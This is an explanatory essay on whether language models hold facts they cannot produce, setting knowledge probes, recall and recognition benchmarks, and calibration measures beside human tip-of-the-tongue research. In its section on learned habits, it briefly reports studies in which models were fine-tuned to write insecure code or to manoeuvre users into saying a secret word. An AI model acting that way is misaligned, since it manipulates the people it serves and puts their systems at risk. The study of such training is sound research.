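# Can language models signal knowledge they hold but cannot articulate?

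## What it means to know something without being able to say it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. In the process it also learns facts, which it stores in its parameters (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), so it can answer many questions without looking anything up. It also gets many wrong, sometimes because it never learned the fact and sometimes because it learned the fact but failed to produce it. People experience the second kind of failure when they can't recall a name but are sure they know it and would recognize it in a list. A partial-access signal is anything a model outputs, does or computes that indicates it holds an answer it has failed to produce. The question is whether models have such signals and how reliable they are.

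In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three openly available models. One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. It never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The researchers then supplied six candidate answers, one at a time. A small classifier that read the model's internal activity ranked both correct candidates above all four wrong ones. When the researchers asked Gemma itself whether each candidate was correct, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980. So the model held information that favoured the right answer, but very little of it reached the output.

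### Storing, recalling and recognising a fact

That case combines storage, recall and recognition, which need separate tests. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests each of them using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions per fact. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test storage, the researchers give the model the Wikipedia passage up to just before Paterson's name and let it continue, or they put a question at the end of the same passage. The fact counts as encoded if the model is right more than half the time on either task. To test recall, they remove the passage and ask plain questions in two phrasings and in both directions (who was the bassist, and which band did Paterson form), and the model has to pass all four. To test recognition,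 they ask the same questions with four options.

By these tests, the strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without extra reasoning. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one success in two attempts but as recalled only after four in four. The definitions affect the comparison between recall and recognition less. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the source text, and 74% when it ran the other way. This disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice questions, where reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four.

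Tests that use real facts leave some doubt because outsiders rarely know what a model read in training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, avoided this problem by training eight models on paraphrases of invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to verify a fact before they could generate it, and for a stretch of training, verification was well above chance while generation was near zero. After further training on unrelated material, generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly. One plausible reason is that a model only has to choose between yes and no to verify a fact, but has to get a whole sequence right out of the full vocabulary to generate it.

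Recognition is therefore the more sensitive test, but it is also easier to pass without knowing the answer. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed answer, the models produced only the new answer but still accepted the old one too, so a "yes" to a supplied answer does not establish that the model holds only that answer.

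A model can also fail a recall test for reasons that have little to do with memory. Much of what strict marking counts as failed recall is an answer in an unexpected form. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on medical exam questions (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower task) and then tested their general knowledge. On a matched set of trivia facts, the share of open answers that exactly matched the key fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. Of 300 newly wrong answers they examined, 77.3% were too wordy or in the wrong format, and a prompt with four worked examples recovered 90% of the 300.

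### Three reasons for silence

A model can leave knowledge unsaid because it fails to retrieve it, because it follows a rule it cannot describe, or because it withholds something it could say. Failed retrieval is the subject here.

A fluent speaker can put adjectives in the right order for a lifetime without being able to state the rule, and unlike a forgotten name, the rule is not about to come to mind. Models also learn rules from examples that never spell them out, although they can sometimes state them. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models could describe policies they had learned through fine-tuning, even though no one had told them what the policies were. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) followed up on this result in the same three settings. A model trained on risky gambles described its own taste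 for risk in every test response. A model trained on insecure code described that habit in 82 to 85% of responses, and models trained to manoeuvre a user into saying a secret word gave fitting descriptions in 56 to 72%. When the researchers applied the internal change behind the gambling habit to the coding test, or the reverse, the rate was only 10 to 22%, so the ability to describe a habit seems specific to that habit. These results don't bear directly on a missing name, because a model might be good at reporting a disposition that shapes its behaviour and very bad at detecting an answer it failed to retrieve.

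### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one, the chosen token joins the text, and the computation runs again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so that repeated attempts can end in different answers. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

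P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, can hide much of what a model knows. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. At the first step the model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, all of which can begin an accepted name for the building. Together these tokens had about half the probability, so sampling would have started correctly about half the time. Greedy decoding instead picked "Mos", which begins a wrong answer but was the most probable single token at 0.312. Yeom and colleagues found this kind of splitting mostly in small models and in models without instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In large assistants,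 greedy decoding more often picks a wrong token because that token's own probability is very high.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model, before it outputs any probabilities. Each layer turns the list of numbers that represents a token into a new list, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property from hidden states. The probe in the Volvo case took the hidden state produced by a question and a candidate answer, and returned a probability that the answer was correct. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on other questions, mostly ones that the model could answer, with one right and one wrong answer to each, and kept the test facts out of its training. If such a probe succeeds, the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it when it answers. In the Volvo case, the model evidently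 made little use of it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Most candidate signals are scores, and a score can be good in two separate ways. It has good calibration if the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so about 60% of answers with a score of 0.6 should be correct. It has good discrimination if it separates one class of cases from another, such as right answers from wrong ones.

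Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 of its answers a confidence of 0.6, and 60 of them are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.5, and 50 of them are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores barely help anyone decide which answers to trust, since the more confident group contains 40 errors and the less confident group contains 50.

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one, with ties counting half. The example has 110 right and 90 wrong answers, which make 9,900 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 60 × 50 = 3,000 pairs, and the two tie in 60 × 40 + 50 × 50 = 4,900. AUROC is then (3,000 + 2,450) / 9,900, or about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores can also discriminate perfectly and still be very badly calibrated. This happens if every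 right answer scores 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, which gives an AUROC of 1.

Gekhman and colleagues similarly measure knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each wrong one and counting the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The Volvo question has two correct and four wrong candidates, which makes eight pairs. Three pairs were ordered correctly when answers were scored by the probability of generating them, five when they were scored by Gemma's own verdicts, and all eight when they were scored by the probe.

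An AUROC means little unless we know which cases count as positive. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) measured how widely 16 models spread their probability over possible first tokens of an answer. This spread separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85, which makes it a respectable error detector. Finding unsaid knowledge requires separating errors about facts the model holds from errors about facts it does not. A score could detect errors very well and still be useless for telling these two kinds apart.

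### What a useful signal must do

A signal that a model knows something it hasn't said must meet three conditions. It must appear even when the model doesn't give the answer, it must differ between facts the model knows and facts it doesn't, and it must contain information beyond what could be predicted from the question alone.

Requiring that the answer be absent excludes much of the research on confidence, which mostly scores answers that models have already given. High confidence in a correct answer is no evidence about what happens when a model fails to produce the answer. Someone must also check that the answer really is missing, and the wordy trivia answers that Chen and colleagues found would fail that check.

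A model's reports of what it knows can look impressive yet be just as common for facts it does not hold. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers inserted the internal representation of a concept such as "bread" into a model's hidden states and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Gemma 3 27B, in the version without assistant training, reported one in roughly 40% of the trials with an insertion and 42.3% of the trials without. The similar rates show that it had no ability to detect insertions, although the first figure alone would have suggested a modest one. The assistant version detected only 10.8% of insertions at one low setting but raised no false alarms, so its rare reports are some evidence of detection. Checking a model's claims to know an answer requires the same comparison, and therefore an independent test of which facts the model holds. Testing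 whether the model rejects wrong answers is not enough because, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, knowing that an answer is wrong does not guarantee knowing the right one.

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. Any model is more likely to hold the answers to some questions than to others, and much of that difference can be predicted without access to the model. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth, and the gap was much wider in small models. Someone could therefore use page views to predict some of what a model holds. A score that only measured how famous the subject was would look like self-knowledge until someone compared it with page views.

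The same caution applies to anything an experimenter adds to the question. Sok and colleagues gave models the first token of the correct answer, and they note that a person who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. As a control, they used questions where the correct first token was not among the model's own likely candidates, and compared it with a wrong first token of the same answer type and similar prior probability. Four models continued the correct token more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, where chance is 50%. The hint alone doesn't explain this result, but the difference in confidence would be a weak guide to the correct answer on any single question.

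## What people can report about a word they cannot recall

Psychologists have faced the same measurement problem with people since the 1960s. They have to find out whether someone who fails to answer a question but insists that they know the answer really does. Most of the research concerns two kinds of report. A feeling of knowing is a judgement, made after failing to recall an answer, that one would recognise it. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person cannot produce a word but feels that they know it and that it is about to come. Experimenters can ask for a feeling of knowing about any missed question, whereas tip-of-the-tongue states occur spontaneously. Young adults report one or two tip-of-the-tongue states a week and older adults two to four, according to *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991).

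### Checking a feeling of knowing

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the method that most later studies use. A person first tries to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they don't get right, they predict whether they would recognise the answer, then see the options (Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter) and pick one. In Hart's two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, participants did better on the questions where they had predicted they would recognise the answer, as they should if the feeling of knowing carries information.

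The usual score for such predictions is the gamma correlation, which compares a person's missed questions two at a time. A pair is concordant if the question with the stronger feeling of knowing is the one that the person went on to recognise. It is discordant if the person recognised the other one. Pairs that tie on either measure do not count. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

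so that 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and −1 means that the feelings point the wrong way every time. Suppose that someone misses 20 questions:

| Prediction | Recognised the answer | Did not recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| "I would recognise it" | 7 | 3 |
| "I would not" | 4 | 6 |

There are 7 × 6 = 42 concordant pairs and 3 × 4 = 12 discordant ones, so gamma is 30 / 54, or about 0.56. AUROC for the same table is lower than this gamma might suggest, because gamma leaves out the pairs that the person's yes-or-no judgement could not separate, while AUROC counts each as half. The 11 recognised and 9 unrecognised answers form 99 pairs, of which 45 tie, so AUROC is (42 + 22.5) / 99, or 0.65. Both measure discrimination and ignore calibration.

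Real values are often lower than in this example. In *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984), 32 students answered questions until each had missed 21. They then ranked these questions by repeatedly choosing, from three at a time, the one whose answer they thought they were most likely to recognise. Gamma between this ranking and later recognition averaged 0.29, which means that the higher-ranked question was the recognised one in about 65% of untied pairs.

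Some of the shortfall comes from the recognition test, because people can pick the right option by luck or by ruling out the others, regardless of any feeling of knowing. Nelson and colleagues therefore also tried a test without wrong options. They flashed the correct answer on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, a little longer each time, until the student could read it. Students needed fewer flashes for answers they had felt they knew, but the relation was weak, with a gamma of −0.16 between the feeling and the number of flashes.

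### Searching for a word on the tip of the tongue

Tip-of-the-tongue states are harder to study because nobody can produce one on demand. For *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966), Brown and McNeill collected many of them by reading definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "ambergris", to 56 undergraduates. Students who recalled the word, or had no idea what it was, waited. Those who were certain they knew the word and expected to recall it at any moment wrote down their guesses at its number of syllables and first letter, along with any similar words that came to mind. Brown and McNeill then read out the word, and the students marked whether it was the one they had been looking for.

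The sessions produced 360 tip-of-the-tongue states. Guesses could be scored in 233 of them, because the student either accepted the word as the one they were seeking or eventually recalled a different word they had been seeking. In these, students gave the right first letter 57% of the time and the right number of syllables equally often. Their average syllable guess rose steadily with the word's true length, from 1.5 for one-syllable words to 3.4 for four-syllable words.

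The similar words that came to mind are perhaps better evidence, since students weren't trying to guess a letter when they thought of them. When searching for "sampan", they thought of Saipan, Siam and sarong, which sound similar, and barge, houseboat and junk, which have similar meanings. Of the similar-sounding words, 49% began with the target's first letter, compared with 8% of the words with similar meanings. This difference would be hard to explain if students had been working only from the definition.

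Accuracy also rose as students got closer to the word. Their first-letter guesses were right 42% of the time when they recognised the word only after hearing it, 56% when they recalled it themselves before hearing it, and 66% when they recalled a different word that they had been looking for. The last figure may be too high, because a student who had already written down "c" may have settled on a word that starts with "c".

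In the same year, Freedman and Landauer (1966), in *Retrieval of long-term memory*, gave people a letter instead of asking for one. The correct initial letter clearly helped people recall answers they had missed, compared with a wrong letter or no letter. The wrong-letter comparison shows that not just any hint is enough, but it does not settle whether the right letter revives a stored word or just makes guessing easier. Sok and colleagues raised the same doubt about cueing language models. Freedman and Landauer also confirmed Hart's result that people could predict better than chance which of their missed questions they would get right in a multiple-choice test.

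### Correct guesses about words that people say they do not know

Brown and McNeill collected letters and syllable counts only from students in a tip-of-the-tongue state, so they could not tell how well students who were not in that state would have guessed. Koriat and Lieblich (1974), in *What does a person in a "TOT" state know ...?*, repeated the experiment with 56 native English speakers in Jerusalem and 62 rare words, and also had people guess when they said they did not know a word.

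They also divided tip-of-the-tongue states by how they ended. The table gives the share of correct guesses in each case. Guesses are scored against the word the experimenter read out, except in the third row, which uses the student's own word.

| How the attempt ended | First letter | Last letter | Syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the tip of the tongue; recognised the word when it was read out | 35% | 47% | 65% |
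| On the tip of the tongue; recalled the right word unaided | 79% | 53% | 92% |
| On the tip of the tongue; rejected the word and named another | 84% | 78% | 88% |
| On the tip of the tongue; rejected the word and could not name another | 11% | 20% | 37% |
| Said that they did not know the word | 10% | 17% | 38% |

The top row shows the classic case, in which someone is stuck on a word and then recognises it. Its figures are much less striking than the overall rates. Koriat and Lieblich found 71% correct first letters across all the states they could score, but in 72% of those states the student had supplied a word other than the intended one. The states in the fourth row look almost exactly like plain ignorance, at least when they are scored against the experimenter's word.

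People who denied knowing a word still got its syllable count right 38% of the time. Koriat and Lieblich explain that people can do this without any memory of the word, by guessing from what is typical of the kind of word the question asks for. They call this class detection. For example, almost anyone can correctly answer whether an unknown research assistant's first name has two syllables or ten, and most people would guess that a new cancer drug's name has at least three. In differential detection, the guess depends on the particular word, so only differential detection could indicate that the word itself is in memory.

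To separate them, Koriat and Lieblich calculated how often guesses and targets would agree if people matched the general pattern of the words but had no idea which word was which. People who said they did not know made 1,217 first-letter guesses. C was the correct letter in 190 of these cases, and people guessed it in 133. If the guesses had nothing to do with the particular word, about 190 × 133 / 1,217 = 21 of the C guesses should have been correct, but 28 were. Over the whole alphabet, the same calculation gives about 78 expected correct guesses, while people made 117. Guesses beat the expected number for ten of the 13 letters that began a target, which is more than chance would easily produce.

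People who said they did not know a word still guessed its first letter slightly more accurately than a good knowledge of English spelling alone would allow. The effect is far weaker than in tip-of-the-tongue states. The correlation between the guessed and true number of syllables was 0.19 when people said they did not know the word, and 0.65 when it was on the tip of their tongue and they then recognised it.

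Koriat and Lieblich caution that the 0.19 could come from links between meaning and form in English rather than from buried knowledge of the words. Medical terms tend to be long and first names short, and a definition that mentions Southeast Asian boats narrows down the likely sounds. A person who uses such links will do better than the overall pattern of the list predicts, even without having met the word. As the class of words suggested by the definition narrows, the difference between knowing about the class and knowing about the target becomes a matter of degree. The data fit this explanation. When students were trying to recall a different word from the experimenter's, their syllable guesses still rose with the length of the experimenter's word. In cases where they never named a word of their own, the average guess rose from 2.0 for one-syllable words to 2.7 for four-syllable words.

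The wording of the question cannot account for every correct attribute, though. In *What Do We Know When We Forget?*, Koriat and Nussinson describe an experiment in which people learned Hebrew translations of invented "Somali" words. People who could not recall a translation could still judge, better than chance, whether it was good or bad, strong or weak, active or passive. An invented word presumably offers few clues about its assigned translation, so people must have retained some trace of the pairing. Koriat and Nussinson also point out that the attributes people report depend on what they were trying to retrieve. People looking for the word that fits a definition report sounds, while people trying to recall a word's meaning report associations. People who have forgotten why they walked into the kitchen can sometimes mimic the hand movement they had come to make.

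### Where the feeling comes from

Hart thought that memory includes a monitor that can detect whether an item is stored even when retrieval fails. In *How Do We Know That We Know?*, Koriat (1993) rejects this theory but explains how such a monitor could work without itself knowing the answer. A computer can check whether a file exists by looking in a directory, without opening the file. A memory with such a directory could avoid long searches for things that are not there. The theory also offers a simple explanation of why the feeling of knowing predicts recognition, since both depend on whether the item is stored.

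Brown and McNeill proposed a more detailed version of direct access. They compared memory for words to a dictionary on punched cards, which a person can search by meaning. The definition of "sextant" might bring up a card with a complete definition but only part of the word legible, such as an initial S and a final T. The person knows this is the right card, can report the letters, and can use them to find "secant" and "sextet", which fit the letters but have the wrong definitions. They first supposed that the middle letters were missing altogether, which predicts that people should also accept an invented word like "sekrant". They never tested that prediction, but they came to prefer the idea that the letters were there in faint print, because people sometimes recalled the whole word without help.

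There is also some evidence that a word can be active in memory while a person fails to recall it. Alan Brown describes an experiment by Yaniv and Meyer in which people who were stuck on a word then had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. They were faster for the missing word than for a control word. Connor, Balota and Neely (1992), in *On the Relation Between Feeling of Knowing and Lexical Decision*, replicated the advantage for words that people strongly felt they knew, but asked whether familiarity with the topic could explain it. A keen sailor will probably feel close to recalling "sextant" and also read it quickly, whether or not the definition had activated the word in memory.

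The main rival theory holds that people feel they know an answer when the terms of the question seem familiar. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, concluded that an early feeling of knowing is not just an early retrieval of the answer. Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) supported a familiarity account. The theory explains how people can judge whether they know an answer before a search of memory has had time to find anything. It can also explain why they are often right, since someone who finds the terms familiar has usually read about the subject and is more likely to have come across the answer.

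Schwartz and Metcalfe tested these theories against each other in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*. People learned pairs of words, each made up of a cue and an answer. They rated some cues for pleasantness beforehand, which made those cues more familiar, and they generated some answers instead of reading them, which made those answers easier to remember. If the feeling of knowing comes from detecting a stored answer, generating the answers should raise it, and if it comes from familiarity, rating the cues should. Rating the cues raised only the feeling of knowing, and generating the answers raised only recall. In a later experiment, people tried to answer general-knowledge questions and were then exposed to some of the questions or answers again. Exposure to either one raised the feeling of knowing. So the answer can probably make some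 difference, but the word-pair results are hard to reconcile with a monitor that simply detects whether the answer is there.

Koriat instead proposes that people try to retrieve the answer and, when they fail, judge whether they know it by how much came to mind and how easily. They cannot tell directly which fragments are correct, so a wrong fragment should strengthen the feeling of knowing just as a correct one does.

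To test this, he needed material that people had no prior knowledge of. Thirty Hebrew-speaking students saw strings of four English consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string, they named colours for 18 seconds, which was meant to stop them rehearsing the letters, and then reported as many letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter but lost all their points for that trial if they reported a wrong one, which discouraged guessing. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to pick the correct string from a set of eight, and tried to pick it.

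The ratings rose steeply with the number of letters reported: 18 for no letters, 21 for one, 40 for two, 64 for three and 88 for four. When Koriat held the number of correct letters constant, more wrong letters went with a higher feeling of knowing in 19 of 20 comparisons, and with worse recognition in 15 of 19. This is a serious problem for the idea that the ratings come from a monitor with access to the stored string, since such a monitor should not produce higher ratings when people report more wrong letters. Familiarity with the question does not explain the result either, because every trial had the same instruction to recall the string.

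Despite this flaw, the students' ratings were quite accurate, with an average gamma of 0.55, because 88.8% of the letters they reported were right. If most of what comes to mind is correct, a person who judges by quantity will usually be correct too. The feeling is then accurate because the memory is, not because people have any special insight into it. So the feeling should mislead people on questions that tend to bring wrong answers to mind, and Koriat had found this pattern in an earlier study. People matched pairs of English opposites with opposites in unrelated languages and rated each match. They gave higher ratings to correct matches on items that most people got right, and to wrong matches on items that most people got wrong.

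The theory also reveals an ambiguity in Hart's method. When asked to name the tiny principality between France and Spain, one person may give no answer and another may say "Liechtenstein". The experimenter counts both as recall failures and asks both whether they would recognise the answer. The second person's judgement may reflect confidence in Liechtenstein rather than any memory of Andorra. People do report stronger feelings of knowing after a wrong answer than after no answer, as expected if they judge by how much comes to mind. Experimenters sometimes tell people that their answer was wrong before asking for the judgement, but this gives them a hint. Someone who hesitated between Tel Aviv and Jerusalem as the capital of Israel and is told that Tel Aviv is wrong can be very sure of recognising the answer.

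Burke and colleagues proposed in 1991 that tip-of-the-tongue states come from weak links between a word's meaning and its sounds. According to Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, a definition activates the word's meaning and grammatical properties, but too little activation reaches its sounds for the person to say it. These links weaken with age, which fits diaries people kept for four weeks, in which younger adults recorded an average of 3.9 tip-of-the-tongue states, middle-aged adults 5.4 and older adults 6.6. The theory also fits what people can report. Italian speakers stuck on a noun can often give its grammatical gender, and people who cannot name a celebrity in a photograph can give the person's profession.

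However, this theory mainly explains why the word fails to come, whereas the other three explain why the person feels that they know it. A weak link could still let a few sounds through, and the person could then judge by their number, as Koriat suggests. The theories conflict only if the weak link is supposed to produce the feeling directly. Some evidence favours such a connection, or at least counts against familiarity as the full explanation. Oliver, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Neither Cue Familiarity nor Semantic Cues Increase the Likelihood ...*, found that making the question more familiar did not make people more likely to get stuck on the same word again. But this null result is weaker evidence than the two dissociations above, and it concerns a different judgement from the one that Schwartz and Metcalfe studied. According to Cleary and Schwartz, the current consensus is that tip-of-the-tongue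 states come from processes that correlate with retrieval but are not directly caused by it.

### False letters and real knowledge

If people judge by how many fragments come to mind, they may well be wrong about the fragments themselves. In *On the Relationship Between Tip-of-the-Tongue States and Partial Recollective Experience*, Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2023) found that people who were free to report letters, sounds or other fragments of a missing word offered more of them in a tip-of-the-tongue state than otherwise, but the fragments were no more likely to be right.

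Many earlier studies would have missed this because they counted correct guesses as a share of all questions rather than of the guesses people offered. Suppose someone offers a first letter in 50 out of 100 tip-of-the-tongue states and gets 10 right, and offers one in 10 out of 100 other cases and gets 2 right. The person is right on 10% of all questions in the first group and 2% in the second, which looks like a large advantage. But 20% of the letters offered are right in both groups, so the person is just more willing to offer a letter when a word seems close.

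Huebert and colleagues then made everyone guess the first letter and say whether they knew it. Scientific American's *That Tip-of-the-Tongue Feeling May Be an Illusion* reports that, averaged over several experiments, guesses were right about 11% of the time in tip-of-the-tongue states and 8% otherwise. But people believed their guess was right in 58% of tip-of-the-tongue states, compared with 7% of other cases. In a further experiment, people also falsely felt that they remembered a detail of the context.

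Brown and McNeill found that 57% of guessed first letters were right, while Huebert and colleagues found 11%. Much of the difference is probably due to the choice of cases. Brown and McNeill left out the 127 states in which the student rejected the experimenter's word and never found another, and when a student had been after a different word, they scored the guess against that word. As a rough check, counting all 772 of Koriat and Lieblich's tip-of-the-tongue states and scoring every guess against the experimenter's word gives about 16% of first letters right, much closer to Huebert and colleagues' result. The figure for people who said they did not know the word was 10%. People who recalled the word unaided had already given the right first letter in 79% of cases, so Brown and McNeill's result need not be an illusion, but a reported letter is poor evidence until the person finds the word.

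There is better evidence that the tip-of-the-tongue state itself is a sign of knowing the word. Cleary, McNeely-White and colleagues (2020), in *The Tip-of-the-Tongue State as a Form of Access to Information*, asked 102 students 100 general-knowledge questions. When students couldn't answer, they said whether the word was on the tip of their tongue, and later chose from four options. They were more likely to choose correctly after a tip-of-the-tongue state. The result is consistent with earlier work, including a 1977 study by Kozlowski in which people recognised 73% of words that had been on the tip of their tongue and 46% of other missing words. The article in Scientific American gives a smaller difference, 55% against 42%. Even 42% is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so people often know something about a missing word even when it isn't on the tip of their tongue.

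These results are compatible if the feeling comes before the letters. Cleary suggests that people may detect something familiar about the question, take it as a sign that something relevant is in memory, and start to search. The search produces letters, most of them wrong, and the person mistakes them for the reason they felt sure. The feeling could then predict recognition, because familiarity and knowledge tend to go together, while the letters added almost nothing to the prediction.

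A tip-of-the-tongue feeling can also affect judgements that have nothing to do with memory. In an earlier study, Cleary found that people thought a pictured celebrity more likely to be ethical when the name was on the tip of their tongue. The feeling also makes people more willing to take risks. In the 2020 experiment, students could gamble on choosing from four options, gaining one point if they were right and losing a quarter of a point if they were wrong, and they were more inclined to do so after a tip-of-the-tongue state. This inclination helped them, as people scored higher when Cleary and colleagues let them decide, after failing to produce a word, whether to risk the options than they did on a standard multiple-choice test.

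## Facts that return with a cue or with more thinking

People who are stuck on a word sometimes get it back after a hint or some more thought. Researchers can test a language model in the same way, using only its answers. If a small change in the conditions turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model probably held the fact already. But it is hard to rule out that the change supplied the answer or made it much easier to guess.

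The mildest change is to reword the question. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. With ten variants per question, 62% of the wrong answers became right under at least one of these conditions. The rewordings don't seem to have leaked the answer, since on average they barely changed its probability.

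One success in so many attempts is weak evidence of knowledge, though. Among the questions that the models eventually got right, the median success rate was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. A model that varies its guesses will sometimes be right by luck, particularly when a question has few plausible answers, so some of the 62% may not reflect knowledge. The models may also know the answers to some of the questions they never got right. As Kim and colleagues point out, trying more rewordings can only move questions out of this group.

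### Five profiles of a fact

WikiProfile, the Wikipedia benchmark that Calderon and colleagues built, uses a stricter test. A model gets eight attempts at each question and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes when given the source passage, and as known if it passes all four plain questions. The researchers ask the plain questions with and without thinking, where thinking means writing intermediate text before answering. Some models are specially trained to do this, while others do it when prompted to reason step by step.

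The combinations give five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for four of the 13 models.

| Profile | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
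| Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Larger models mainly have fewer missing facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Over the same range, the share that the models had encoded but could not recall without thinking rose from about 14% to 40%.

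When a large model answers wrongly, it is therefore more likely than a small one to have encoded the fact. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 38.5% of the facts, but it had encoded 88% of those. Gemma 3 1B had encoded about 14% of the facts it failed to recall. Assuming that GPT-5 has encoded every fact it fails to recall would be right 88% of the time on this benchmark, so a partial-access signal is useful only if it is more accurate than that assumption. These proportions may differ for facts less prominent than those in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages.

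### Could a model infer the answer from the passage?

All these figures depend on the encoding test, which gives the model a lot of help. The passage about Love and Money, for example, names the band's other three founders before it stops. Other passages might let a strong model work out the missing words without remembering them, and the study would then count a good inference as a stored fact.

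Calderon and colleagues took precautions against this. The answer never appears in the passage before the gap. They built the benchmark with Gemini-2.5-Pro and told it to skip anything easy to guess, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. A later check removed 31.5% of the remaining facts because their direct and reversed questions matched poorly or were too easy. They switched thinking off during the encoding test so that the model could not reason its way to the answer in writing. When they raised the pass mark from 50% to 99%, which effectively requires every gradable answer to be right, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts.

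These precautions weaken the objection but do not remove it. A language model judged which answers were too easy to guess, and one example in its instructions rates "banana plants" as an excellent missing answer in a passage about Panama disease. Someone who had never heard of the disease might well guess bananas. A stricter pass mark doesn't help much, because a model can make the same inference eight times in a row. Even with thinking switched off, a model can combine several clues in its hidden states.

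The researchers also checked 237 facts by hand and removed 43. They chose facts on which four strong models had all failed at least one question, so the check was well suited to finding faulty questions but poorly suited to finding answers that models can guess.

Gemma 3 1B was given the same passages and encoded only 14% of the facts, so most of the answers aren't obvious to just any fluent model, though larger models are presumably better at inference. Some answers are also harder to infer than others. A country or a type of plant might follow from the rest of the text, but nothing in the passage about Love and Money suggests the name Bobby Paterson. The true share of encoded facts in the strongest models is probably somewhat below 95 to 98%, but it would be surprising if inference explained most of that figure. Passages about events after a model's training data ends would be a cleaner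 test, because any correct answers would have to come from inference.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Gemini-3-Pro encoded almost as many facts from little-read Wikipedia pages as from popular ones, but it was much worse at recalling the facts from little-read pages. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited fifth. Calderon and colleagues found that the gap in recall was substantially larger than the gap in encoding for ten of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had not encoded many of the facts from little-read pages.

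They conclude that rare facts are in the model but hard to reach. Inferring answers from the passage would produce a similar pattern, though, because it would inflate the encoding score most for facts the model had never learned. One result counts against this explanation: even without a passage, thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of encoded popular facts by 11.3.

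Reversed questions provide evidence of storage that doesn't depend on the passage. For 40 to 50% of the facts counted as unknown, the larger models failed only when the question reversed the order of the source text. If a model can name Bobby Paterson as the bassist of Love and Money but can't name the band he formed, it has recalled the connection from a plain question, though only in one direction.

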